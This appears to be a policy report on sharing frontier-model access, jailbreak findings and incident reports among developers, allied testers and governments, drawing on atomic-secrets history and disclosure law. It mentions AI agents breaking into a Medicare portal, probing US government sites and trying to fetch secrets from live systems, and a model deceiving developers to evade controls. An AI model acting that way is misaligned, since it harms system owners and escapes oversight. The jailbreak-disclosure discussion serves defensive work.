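The developer can also monitor hosted use. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, points out that this is harder once users hold the weights themselves. When a key was stolen at Anthropic's contractors, Anthropic cut off the access within an hour and a half of learning about it, which is impossible with stolen weights. But the workers had already been able to use Mythos Preview for two weeks, and Anthropic found out only through an outside tip.

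Testers add most to the risk of a leak through their own findings. Suppose a British tester discovers a jailbreak on Monday and reports it to the developer on Wednesday. Until Wednesday, only the tester can leak it. After that, both can, until a repair makes the jailbreak nearly worthless. Prompt reporting and repair would shorten the time between discovery and repair without taking away anybody's access.

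Withholding hosted access might even lead some attackers to target the developer instead. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects in its risk report that the incentive to steal weights will grow as the company closes off other ways of extracting a model's abilities. This applies more to customers and distillers than to government testers, but a spy service that can no longer reach a model through a tester's account would have more reason to steal the weights.

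In the United States, CAISI's agreements allow for tests in classified environments, where computers are usually cut off from the internet. Testing a model there could require a copy of the weights on government machines. It is not publicly known whether any developer has supplied one. If one has, the home government's testers may add more risk of weight theft than AISI does, even though they get access first.

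### What data would settle the dispute

The most useful missing information is how AISI, CAISI and the main private evaluators would score if the assessors who rated the developers rated them just as strictly. The results could stay confidential as long as the officials who decide on access could see them. The assessors would need to rate how evaluators handle findings as well as model weights, because findings are most of what a foreign tester could leak.

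Waiting for real leaks would take too long. A testing institute with a 2% yearly risk of a leak has a 94% chance of going three years without one, and an institute with a 10% risk still has a 73% chance, so three years without a leak would barely distinguish the two. Staged attacks would produce evidence much sooner. RAND's third security level already requires developers to hire an elite outside team to attack their systems and test for insider threats. The same team could attack a testing institute and compare how often it got in there with how often it got into developers' systems.

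Developers and testers could also report breaches and near misses in confidence to a body that both trust, along with how many people had access, to what and for how long. The body could then calculate how often breaches and near misses occur relative to the amount of access. Marking what each recipient receives would help to trace leaks. The copy of Mistral's model that appeared online carried a watermark. A developer could similarly give each institute a slightly different version of a document, so that a leaked copy would show which institute it came from.

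## Why partners stop sharing after a breach, and what brings them back

When a watermark traces a leaked document to one testing institute, the document's supplier has to decide whether to keep sharing with that institute. The leak is evidence that the institute is careless, but the institute may just have been unlucky. Past breaches between allied governments suggest that the decision often depends less on the leak than on what the supplier still wants from its partner.

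### How much a leak should change a supplier's mind

Suppose a supplier thinks there is a 20% chance that a partner is careless with secrets. Careless partners leak in 30% of years, and careful ones in 5%. These figures are illustrative. Out of 100 such partners, 20 would be careless and six of those would leak in a given year. Of the 80 careful ones, four would leak. So if the supplier traces a leak to a partner, the chance that this partner is careless is:

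0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04) = 60%

The leak triples the chance that the partner is careless, but it only doubles the chance of a leak the following year, from 10% to 20%, because even careless partners usually keep secrets. Whether the supplier should stop sharing depends on the benefits. If a year of sharing brings benefits equal to 15% of the harm from a leak, the supplier was right to share before but should stop now, whereas at 25% it should continue.

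| What the supplier has learned | Chance the partner is careless | Chance of a leak next year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 10% |
| The partner leaked | 60% | 20% |
| One of five partners leaked, but nobody knows which | 24% | 11% |
| The partner leaked, then passed a strict inspection | 33% | 13% |
| The partner leaked, then had six years without a leak | 19% | 10% |

An untraced leak should change the supplier's opinion of each partner much less. If one of five partners leaked, each has only a one-in-five chance of being the source, and the other four got through the year without a leak, which counts slightly in their favour. So the estimate for each partner rises from 20% to just 24%. It should rise even less if the leak could have come from the supplier's own staff.

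The supplier may still have good reason to cut off all five. A spy who copied one report will probably copy the next. If the unknown spy passes on half of what they see, a new secret sent to all five partners has a 50% chance of leaking, even though the supplier trusts each partner almost as much as before. A short suspension avoids that risk while investigators look for the source, and the supplier doesn't have to accuse an ally on weak evidence. But if the spy is on the supplier's own staff, suspending the partners won't stop the leaks.

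Trust comes back slowly. On these figures, a partner that has leaked needs six years without another leak to get back below 20%, and those years count only if it is still receiving secrets. A supplier that stops sharing completely can't learn whether the partner has improved, because the partner has nothing to leak.

An inspection could provide evidence sooner. If 90% of careful partners and 30% of careless ones would pass, a pass lowers the estimated chance that a partner is careless from 60% to 33%. Real checks can be weaker. In 1947, MI5, Britain's security service, watched the physicist Klaus Fuchs for several months and failed to discover that he was a Soviet spy. *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) explains that Fuchs had temporarily stopped contacting his Soviet handlers.

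### Why suppliers withdraw

In *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing*, the political scientist James Igoe Walsh uses "defection" to mean breaking an agreement to share fully and honestly. A recipient defects if it deliberately passes a secret to a third country, or if a spy on its staff does so without its knowledge. Suppliers can defect too, by inventing information, exaggerating its reliability or secretly withholding it.

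In most areas of international politics, a state that breaks an agreement damages its reputation. Walsh argues that this penalty works poorly for agreements to share secrets, because the injured state can't accuse its partner without revealing what it shared. So when a government stops sharing without giving a reason, outsiders can't tell whether it caught its partner leaking or changed its policy.

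Concern about leaks is only one of several reasons to withdraw.

| Reason for withdrawing | What worries the supplier | What might bring sharing back |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about security | A spy or a careless employee at the partner | Vetting, inspections, better systems |
| Onward disclosure | The partner deliberately tells a third country | Originator control, and a record of respecting it |
| Conflicting interests | The partner uses the information to oppose the supplier's policy | A common threat, or sharing only where the two agree |
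| Commercial rivalry | The partner's companies profit from the secret | Payment, or limits on commercial use |
| Domestic politics | Critics at home blame officials for the next leak | Visible reforms, or a change of law or leadership |
| Little in return | Sharing costs more than it brings | Skills, materials or access that the supplier needs |

A breach can also help officials who want to stop sharing for reasons unrelated to security. An official who already thought that an ally's companies were profiting from shared secrets can cite a leak as grounds for stopping, and may find that argument easier to make in public.

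Distrust doesn't have to end sharing if the supplier can supervise its partner. Walsh lists five precautions. States can limit sharing to topics where their interests align, specify exactly what they will share, monitor each other, build in penalties, or reorganise a partner's security services. Walsh calls the last three hierarchy because they give the stronger state some control over the weaker one.

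After the Second World War, the United States used such controls in West Germany. It wanted intelligence on the Soviet military from the Gehlen Organization, a group led by a former German intelligence chief, but feared that Soviet spies had infiltrated the group. The CIA therefore paid for much of the group's work, placed its own staff in every department and insisted on learning its employees' names. Britain, which the United States trusted more, accepted lighter controls, such as common security procedures and probably limits on how widely it could circulate American intelligence. States did share intelligence in both of Walsh's cases, so the cases show that supervision can make up for distrust, but not how often distrust prevents sharing altogether.

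### What a secure channel adds

In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson study a related problem, which they call a disclosure dilemma. A government has secret evidence that another state has broken an international rule. Publishing the evidence would help enforce the rule but might also reveal how the government got it. If the evidence came from a tapped telephone, for instance, the target would stop using that line.

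Companies' secrets create the same difficulty. In a trade dispute with the European Union over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to reveal its shipbuilders' input costs, arguing that competitors would benefit. The other parties couldn't tell whether it was protecting its companies or hiding a violation.

Carnegie and Carson's solution, in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), is an international organisation that receives sensitive details from a government in confidence, has its experts check them, and publishes only its conclusions. The organisation must be able to protect the material and have a reputation for judging it impartially. Carnegie and Carson tested this mainly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and found that governments shared more intelligence with the agency as the agency became better at protecting it.

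Partners may keep sharing information through systems they know aren't fully secure. A staff member at one organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. The members kept using those systems because the systems still kept out nearly everyone else. After a leak, a supplier of information that thinks this way would assess how much protection is left, and would stop sharing only if the remaining risk outweighed the benefit.

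The theory applies only partly to AI testing. A government that reports a hidden nuclear plant wants the agency to act on the report, so it has a strong reason to accept some risk. A developer that lets a foreign institute try an unreleased model may want nothing from that institute except a good relationship. The theory fits better when a developer reports a break-in or a dangerous jailbreak, because it needs others to act on the report.

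### Atomic secrets, 1946 to 1958

Britain and the United States merged their atomic bomb projects in 1943, and in November 1945 their leaders called for "full and effective cooperation" in peacetime. They soon disagreed about what this meant. Britain wanted help building reactors to make plutonium, but President Truman said he had agreed to share only basic science. American officials also disliked the idea of helping to build such reactors in a country so exposed to attack, according to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memo apparently written for a 1953 summit.

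The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act, then ended most technical exchange. While Congress was debating the bill, British police arrested the physicist Alan Nunn May, who had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, and this breach contributed to the restrictions. But the quarrel over reactors was about how much help Britain should get, and would have existed without any spy. The secrecy of the wartime agreement also hurt Britain, because most members of Congress didn't know it existed. Winston Churchill later said that the Act's sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, had told him there would have been no such Act if Congress had known about the agreement.

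The Act did not end cooperation that the United States needed. In WGBH's *McMahon Act and the Sharing of Nuclear Information*, a British participant recalls that the two countries kept working together on raw materials and intelligence. Uranium gave Britain some leverage. From July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally, which left Britain with more than it could use while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 they agreed to give the United States most of the ore and to exchange information in nine areas. Ore remained useful to America's partners for years. A policy paper in the US State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs* includes getting help in obtaining ore among the aims of telling other countries more about atomic weapons.

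In 1949 the Americans offered to make bombs available to Britain if Britain cut back its own programme. Britain didn't want to depend entirely on another country for the bomb, so it proposed a smaller programme of its own alongside American bombs. The talks stopped after the British authorities arrested Fuchs in February 1950. He had worked on the American bomb during the war with a British security clearance.

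Historians disagree about how much damage Fuchs did to the alliance. Kassimeris and Price describe the effect on relations as hugely detrimental, but according to *What's the Context?* (2020), a post on the UK government's history blog, the case did not change the fundamentals of atomic cooperation. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if we separate intelligence from weapons, because intelligence sharing survived but the proposed exchange of bombs did not.

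That exchange might have failed even without Fuchs, because it already had powerful opponents, including Lewis Strauss of the US Atomic Energy Commission and two senators on the committee that oversaw atomic energy. Arneson blames the 1946 Act for the limits on sharing and doesn't mention Fuchs. The omission proves little, since he wrote the memo in a hurry and the Act would have restricted sharing in any case.

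The arrest also made sharing politically harder to defend. Senator John Bricker said it confirmed his opposition to using foreign scientists on atomic projects, and Senator Joseph McCarthy gave his first major speech about communist infiltration within days. American officials who dealt with intelligence were calmer. Walsh writes that they thought the Soviet Union had been about equally successful at getting spies into both countries. If so, the Fuchs case was poor evidence that Britain was more careless than the United States.

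Britain tried to repair its reputation with positive vetting, which meant investigating the backgrounds of people in atomic work instead of only checking their names against existing files. The Americans wanted to see more of the results. In March 1950, a memo to the US Attorney General proposed that foreign intelligence services send a report on each person they cleared to work on the American programme, not just notice of the clearance.

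Better vetting was not enough to restore sharing. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told advisers that Britain was fully investigating new applicants and had agreed to do the same for existing staff, but he thought exchanges would still be very difficult "in the present atmosphere". One cause of that atmosphere was another British spy, Donald Maclean, who had sat on the two countries' joint atomic committee and fled to the Soviet Union in 1951.

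Congress loosened the law slightly in 1954. Two years later, President Eisenhower offered Britain the technology for nuclear submarine engines. With an election approaching, he withdrew the offer after the congressional committee questioned whether it was legal and whether British security was good enough.

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and in November Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb. Congress changed the law the following summer, and the United States and Britain signed a new agreement on 3 July 1958. Lowry (2018), a personal blog, relays the view that British security seemed less important once the Soviet Union was apparently ahead and Britain had its own hydrogen bomb. The blog is a weak source, but the wording of the agreement supports this view. The preamble in the UK Government's *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes*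 (1958) notes that both countries had made "substantial progress" with atomic weapons, and Congress had made such progress a condition of receiving weapons data.

Commercial interests and legal limits remained. The committee objected to paying Britain $30 per gram for plutonium that cost $12 to make. According to UK Parliament's *United Kingdom and USA Atomic Energy*, the prime minister told MPs that American law still barred the transfer of complete weapons.

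The long break forced Britain to work out for itself much of what the Americans already knew. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952, but the 1949 offer could have given it American bombs sooner. The United States also missed out on British ideas. When weapons scientists from the two countries met in 1958, according to one British participant, the Americans called a recess after hearing what the British had achieved. The British had a design for a six-inch nuclear shell, a size the Americans had tried without success.

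### The diplomatic cables of 2010

In 2010, Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 State Department cables and gave them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them with several newspapers that November. The cables came from a database that the department had opened to other agencies after the 11 September 2001 attacks, when investigators criticised agencies for keeping information from one another.

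The leak clearly caused the restrictions that followed. The State Department disconnected its database of cables from SIPRNet, the military network Manning had used, which took the cables away from a very large number of people who had done nothing wrong. The Defense Department stopped most computers on that network from copying files to discs or USB drives, leaving about 12% able to do so. This blocked the method Manning had used to remove the files without stopping analysts from reading them.

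Officials could still send a cable directly to an office that needed it. The main loss was the ability to search for cables that nobody had thought to send, which the database was meant to provide. No public estimate shows how often this mattered, because analysts don't know about the useful cables they never see.

In October 2011, President Obama ordered agencies to set up programmes for detecting insiders who might leak, and created a task force to help them, in order to make wide sharing safer. The State Department had called the disconnection temporary, but it is unclear whether the department ever restored all the access SIPRNet users had lost.

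The cables also contained what foreign officials had told American diplomats in confidence, so other governments had reason to doubt that the United States could protect what they shared. In *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing*, a review of a book by Walsh in a CIA journal, Webb asked whether some partners would scale back their sharing. The US defence secretary, Robert Gates, thought the worst fears were exaggerated and said that governments deal with the United States because it is in their interest, not because they believe it can keep secrets.

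Gates had reason to play down the damage, but Mexico's reaction fits this explanation. President Felipe Calderón was angry about cables that criticised Mexico's security forces, and the American ambassador resigned in March 2011. But the two governments kept working together against drug gangs because both still needed to.

### The Discord leaks of 2023

In April 2023, journalists discovered that secret American documents had been circulating on Discord, a chat platform. Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had posted them. Many of the documents concerned the war in Ukraine, and some showed that the United States was spying on its allies. The FBI arrested Teixeira within days, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

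This leak also led directly to restrictions, mostly inside the US government. The Pentagon shortened the distribution lists for some highly classified briefings, and the Air Force temporarily gave the intelligence work of Teixeira's unit to other units.

Investigators knew who was responsible, so they could find out how the leak had happened. The Air Force's inspector general found that colleagues had noticed Teixeira looking at intelligence he didn't need, and that some supervisors had failed to report it properly. The Air Force disciplined 15 people. In the trust calculation, a traced leak raised the chance of carelessness to 60%. Evidence that supervisors had ignored warnings should raise it much further, while evidence that a unit had been deceived despite following every rule should lower it.

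The Pentagon then tightened its controls so that it could keep circulating secrets. In July 2023, the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, ordered the department to compile a full record of the secure rooms where staff read classified material, assign officers to track top-secret documents, and set up an office to deal with insider threats. It is not publicly known how much harm the shorter distribution lists caused. Ukraine reportedly changed some military plans, but in response to the leak rather than the restrictions.

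South Korea had good reason to be angry, since one document appeared to describe its officials' private discussions about sending ammunition that might end up in Ukraine. Yet less than three weeks after the documents made headlines, its president agreed in Washington with President Biden to consult more closely on nuclear planning. South Korea still relied on the United States for protection against North Korea. Even so, South Korean officials may have become more guarded in what they told the Americans, and as Walsh points out, this kind of withholding is hard to detect.

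### How AISI's case differs

AISI lost access for about six weeks, whereas Britain waited more than eight years after Fuchs's arrest for the 1958 agreement. One likely reason is that no one is known to have accused AISI of a leak, so it had no damaged reputation to repair. Another is that the White House had only made a request, which it could drop without asking Congress to change a law.

The June directive against Anthropic is closer to the historical cases, because it followed a reported breach and ended only after the company improved its safeguards and made promises to the government. Some of those promises, such as assigning staff to work alongside government evaluators, resemble the supervision that Walsh describes, although here the government was supervising an American company rather than a foreign partner.

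The cable and Discord leaks both began inside the US government, so they are weak evidence of what a supplier does when a foreign partner leaks. They are more useful for thinking about a breach at a developer. AISI sends jailbreaks to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both had break-ins, so it has some reason to worry about their security. It also has a strong reason to keep reporting, because the companies can't fix a fault they don't know about. AISI would probably continue and ask for better protection, judging by the responses to the 2010 and 2023 leaks.

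Britain would find it hard to regain lost access to AI models the way it regained access to atomic secrets. In the 1950s it built its own hydrogen bomb, which gave the Americans both a reason to share and less to lose by sharing. Training its own frontier model would be a huge undertaking for the British government, and AISI's budget is for testing models. Britain can now offer the skill of its testers, but this gives it less leverage than uranium did in 1947, when the Americans had few other sources of ore. Developers can also get tests from CAISI or METR.

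A delay in sharing also does a different kind of damage with AI than it did with atomic weapons. Weapon designs stayed useful for years, so Britain still gained a great deal when exchange resumed in 1958. A frontier model may be the newest of its kind for only a few months. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 by the end of November, less than three months after Mythos 5.1. Regaining access in October could help AISI with the later model, but it was too late to test Mythos 5.1 before release.

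## Sharing some information and withholding the rest

Under tiered sharing, different recipients get different material, at different times and under different safeguards. Anthropic, for example, had options between giving AISI full access to Mythos 5.1 and giving it nothing. It could have offered the model with its safeguards on, a few days of testing once the Americans had finished, or a summary of Anthropic's own test results.

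Sharing only some information could work because the parties want different things. US officials want time to repair American systems, developers want to keep their designs secret, and allied testers want to measure what a model can do.

### Limits on how testers use a model

Hosted access, which AISI already uses for American models, removes the risk that a tester will lose the weights. The main drawback is that the tester can't look inside the model or train it further without the developer's help.

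Developers can lessen that drawback. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. A tester with black-box access can only send prompts and read the responses. Grey-box access adds some internal data, and white-box access adds all of it and lets the tester train the model. A developer can provide some grey-box and white-box tools through an online interface while keeping the weights on its own computers.

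One such tool shows how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 tries, a tester who can only read answers needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester who can see the probabilities may need only one try. But somebody who collects enough of these probabilities can work out the model's size and parts of its architecture, so a developer may refuse to share them.

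Hosted access also reveals the tester's secrets to the developer. If a British ministry used an American company's hosted model to search its software for flaws, it would be sending the company that software and getting back a list of weaknesses. This matters little for AISI's tests on simulated networks, but a lot for repairing real British systems.

Testing at the developer's site keeps documents and internal tools in the building, so the developer can show outsiders more of them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this with embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues recommend document review rooms and escorts, which other industries use routinely. But visiting testers can't use their own equipment and can't easily talk in private. Government testers would also be unwise to bring classified test questions into a company's offices.

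Logged access means recording who opened which file or sent which prompt. Logs make a leak easier to trace and may deter people who know about them, but they don't prevent one. The White House's unpublished framework reportedly requires logs during its 30-day reviews. Charnock and colleagues propose adding accounts that expire automatically and limiting each evaluator to the information the work requires. The drawback for testers is that a developer who can read every prompt learns the test questions and could train its next model to pass the tests. An outside body could hold the logs instead and open them only after a suspected breach.

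### Limits on timing, detail and staff

Of these methods, only delay addresses the White House's worry about unrepaired American systems. A British tester with hosted access, a security clearance and complete logs still has a tool that can find weak points in those systems.

But pre-release testing is often so short that a small delay uses up all of it. According to Charnock and colleagues, some evaluators get more than 20 business days, but AISI and the private evaluator Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the home government had taken that time for itself, AISI would have had only the public version. That version's safeguards hide its full abilities, and its usage limits can prevent testers from running enough trials. A delay is therefore a compromise only if the developer guarantees the ally some testing time before launch.

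A summary with the method removed reduces the harm from a leak, because a thief who gets it still has to work out the attack. Researchers already publish this way. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in language models, makes cleaned-up prompts and scoring rules public but shares full transcripts only with affected companies and with reviewers under confidentiality. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) suggests that public reports could include overall results, model versions and broad types of attack. However, a tester who has only the summary can't reproduce the attack or check that a repair stops it.

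Using only staff with security clearances lets testers work with classified material and reduces the risk from insiders, though it doesn't eliminate it. Klaus Fuchs had a clearance when he passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. Requiring clearances also shrinks the pool of people an institute can hire and restricts what they may discuss with outside experts.

Britain used this method from 2010, when engineers with British security clearances began examining the software of the Chinese company Huawei at a centre Huawei ran in Banbury. They could read the source code, but for years they could not confirm that it matched the software running in British telephone networks. Outsiders who test an AI model on its developer's computers similarly need some proof that the company will release the model they tested.

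Charnock and colleagues would adjust how much access to the model is given. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, whereas a large increase in abilities might justify white-box access. They think safeguards can probably control the added risk, but they base this on practice in other industries, not on measured leaks from AI testers. Their access levels also don't specify whether a British institute should get the same access as an American one.

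These methods protect developers well. They can also give allied testers most of what they need to measure a model's abilities, if the testers get it early enough. But they are less useful to allied governments that want to repair their own networks. US officials would also still have to accept that a trusted ally may sometimes have a powerful model before every American system is safe.

### Coordinated disclosure

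Software researchers have spent about three decades working out who should learn of a flaw and when. In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, gives it time to prepare a fix and then publishes the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days. If the fix arrives in time, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can install it.

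Jailbreaks are harder to handle because the same one may work on several companies' models. Someone who finds one may have to tell competing developers at the same time, and one careless company could expose the others before they fix their models. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes the Vultron protocol, a formal model of how several companies can coordinate, but recommends no simple fix for this problem. Under the protocol, participants agree to an embargo, or period of silence, which they should end if the flaw becomes public or attacks begin.

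*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that would sort reports by subject. Meta, for instance, could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency could subscribe to reports relevant to cybersecurity. This would get reports to the right people faster. But a centre that stored working jailbreaks for many models would be as tempting a target as GOLD EAGLE's collection of software flaws. It would be safer for the centre to hold only summaries and let each finder send the jailbreak itself directly to the affected developer.

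### An example with stolen evaluation files

Suppose a developer discovers on day 1 that somebody has copied a folder of its evaluation files. The files include the exact prompts for a jailbreak that gets the developer's hosted model to write attack code, and a transcript in which the model finds a flaw in another company's payroll software. The developer will have a new classifier ready on day 14, and the payroll company will publish a fix on day 25.

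| Recipient | Day 1 | Day 30 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home government | News of the theft, traces of the intruder, the full jailbreak and the payroll flaw | The classifier's test results and early findings about the break-in | The full incident report |
| Allied tester | News of the theft, the type of jailbreak, the affected models and a warning about the payroll software | The full jailbreak, which it has had since day 14 to test the repair | The incident report, without details of the developer's defences |
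| Exposed company | The payroll flaw, and a warning that a thief may know about it | Any signs that someone has tried to exploit the flaw | The public summary |
| Public | Nothing, unless attacks begin | News of the theft, and advice to install the payroll fix | A summary of the jailbreak without the prompts |

The home government needs the full jailbreak on day 1 because its investigators may recognise the thief's methods and CAISI can help test the fix. Sharing it with a few named officials should be enough for both jobs.

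An allied tester can do little with the jailbreak prompts until there is a repair to test, and sharing them before day 14, while the jailbreak still works, would add risk. The warning about the payroll software is more urgent because British ministries may use the software and could disconnect it while they wait for the fix. The developer should therefore let the tester pass this warning to its national cybersecurity agency without asking again.

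To write a fix, the payroll company needs every detail of its own flaw, but not the jailbreak that led the model to find it. Sharing the jailbreak would give one more organisation a way to attack others.

The public has a strong claim to know about the theft, but an announcement on day 1 would alert other criminals to an unfixed flaw in the payroll software. That reason for secrecy disappears once the fix is available. The prompts should stay secret even on day 90 if they also work on open-weight models, because no developer can repair the copies people have already downloaded.

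If somebody posts the jailbreak online on day 5, most of the reasons for waiting disappear and the developer should warn everyone immediately. The developer can also search its records for the stolen prompts to learn whether anyone has used them. If the evidence suggests that the theft originated at the allied institute, the developer should keep the details of its investigation from the institute but still send it the warnings, because the thief already has everything in them.

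The schedule gives the home government the most information and gives it first. The ally waits two weeks for the method, but couldn't use it any sooner. However, the law would probably require few of these notices, so the schedule relies heavily on the developer's goodwill.

### Notices the law requires

California's SB 53 has applied to developers of frontier models since January 2026. They must report four kinds of incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

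- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The last of these does not count if it happens in a test meant to provoke it. The stolen files fit none of the four. The OpenAI agent's break-in to Australia's Medicare portal probably did not either, because nobody is known to have been hurt.

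The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Serious incidents are those that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or violations of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, including five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights. It is unclear whether the theft of evaluation files would count before anybody used them.

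Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill mainly covers organisations that provide essential or digital services. These organisations would have 24 hours to tell their regulator and the NCSC about a significant incident, and 72 hours to send a fuller report, according to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025). Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) describes a further duty on technology providers to notify customers. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November.

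| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | Whether they may pass it abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | The law names federal and state bodies, but no foreign ones |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Yes, to foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements |
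| UK Bill | 24 hours, then 72 hours for a fuller report | The regulator and the NCSC | Only to certain partner countries |

SB 53 also requires developers to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's public-records law does not apply to the reports, and state officials must consider trade secrets and security before sharing them. An allied government would probably learn of a report only if federal officials passed it along.

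The British government proposed an amendment about AI incidents on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government wants to learn how such incidents happen and prevent more of them, and will leave the details to later regulations. The same package limits international sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). On that description, Britain could not share a report with Japan, for example.

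Companies would also have some control over where their information goes. The UK government's *Information sharing* (2025) says that anyone who wants to pass on information for a purpose the rules don't cover needs the consent of any business the information identifies. This resembles originator control, except that consent comes from the business identified instead of whoever supplied the report.

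The amendment may miss useful warnings. Miller's *Cyber security* says the amendment lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller's company caught an agent trying to fetch secrets from its live systems. The company's defences stopped the agent, so there was no incident to report. Ministers had said on 12 October that they would look at how to identify and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). Miller says any such reporting under the Bill would be voluntary.

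The Bill's reach over American developers is also uncertain. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that a developer could count as a critical supplier if a British energy company or data centre used its model. Smith worries that this would slow British access to new models, and cites research that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US. Those delays came before the amendment, so they aren't evidence of its effects. But because developers already launch some models late in Britain or not at all, ministers have a reason to keep reporting duties simple.

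Companies sometimes warn people even when the law doesn't clearly require it. In early October, OpenAI alerted US agencies after its agents behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, although the incidents did not appear to expose any non-public information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*.

### What the United States agreed to tell China

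In late September, President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua, gives a matching account. The Los Angeles Times reports that Trump also agreed to share information on AI dangers, but later said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it wanted to keep its lead.

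Those two positions are compatible if the United States shares warnings of hazards without transferring capability. For example, if agents built on an American model broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a message giving the agents' network addresses would help the hospital block them but wouldn't help a Chinese company train a better model. Sharing the model's weights or training methods would help the company do that.

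Testing methods are harder to classify. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Advice to disconnect test machines from the internet is safe to share, and the United States would benefit if Chinese laboratories followed it. A detailed procedure for getting a model to hack as well as it can is closer to a transfer of capability, because the recipient could use it to improve the hacking performance of its own models.

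If an American AI agent gets into a well-defended network, even a plain warning to China can reveal what American models can now do. Officials might delay the warning for that reason, or because it would embarrass an American company. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

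Triolo also notes that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. SB 53 would not reliably keep Washington informed, since it covers few incidents in which nobody is hurt and sends reports to California first. American officials might therefore learn about an intrusion into a Chinese system too late to warn anyone. Shortly before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

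The United States kept the two subjects separate that week. On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. At the Shenzhen meeting, the presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, Bessent said afterwards (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). If Washington can warn a rival about AI incidents while restricting its chips, it can send the same warnings to Britain and Australia while withholding a new model.

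### When a warning gives away the method

A warning has to be specific enough for people to act on, but an attacker may be able to use the same details to find the weakness. The MLCommons benchmark suggests asking whether a disclosure only records a weakness or materially reduces the effort, skill or resources needed to exploit it. The answer can change within days as other people add what they know.

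In 2008, the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. Several software makers released fixes together on 8 July, and Kaminsky asked other experts not to speculate publicly about the details until he gave a talk in August. One of them published a largely correct guess on 21 July, a security company accidentally confirmed it, and working attack code appeared within days. The details had stayed secret for 13 days, which gave careful organisations time to install the fix, but many others remained exposed.

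AI models can make this guessing faster. Suppose a program has a flaw in one of its 100 parts, an attacker's model can check one part a day, and the maker needs 20 days to prepare a fix. If a warning names only the program, the attacker has a 20% chance of finding the flaw before the fix is ready. If the warning narrows the flaw to five parts, the attacker will find it within five days.

The precise warning also helps defenders more, because they can switch off the faulty part and keep using the rest of the program. With the vague one, they may have to disconnect everything. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This kept attackers away but also stopped customers and citizens from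 using the sites.

The objection is weakest for jailbreaks of hosted models. The developer can fix the flaw on its own computers before warning the public, and attackers can't compare the old and new versions of its classifier as they can with published software. In the stolen-files example, the thief already has the method, so a warning can help only other attackers.

The case for withholding details is much stronger for weaknesses that nobody can repair quickly, such as a jailbreak of an open-weight model or a flaw in encryption that will take years to replace. The NSA's December warning did not name the weak algorithms, but Filippo Valsorda could still make a good guess at them from its wording.
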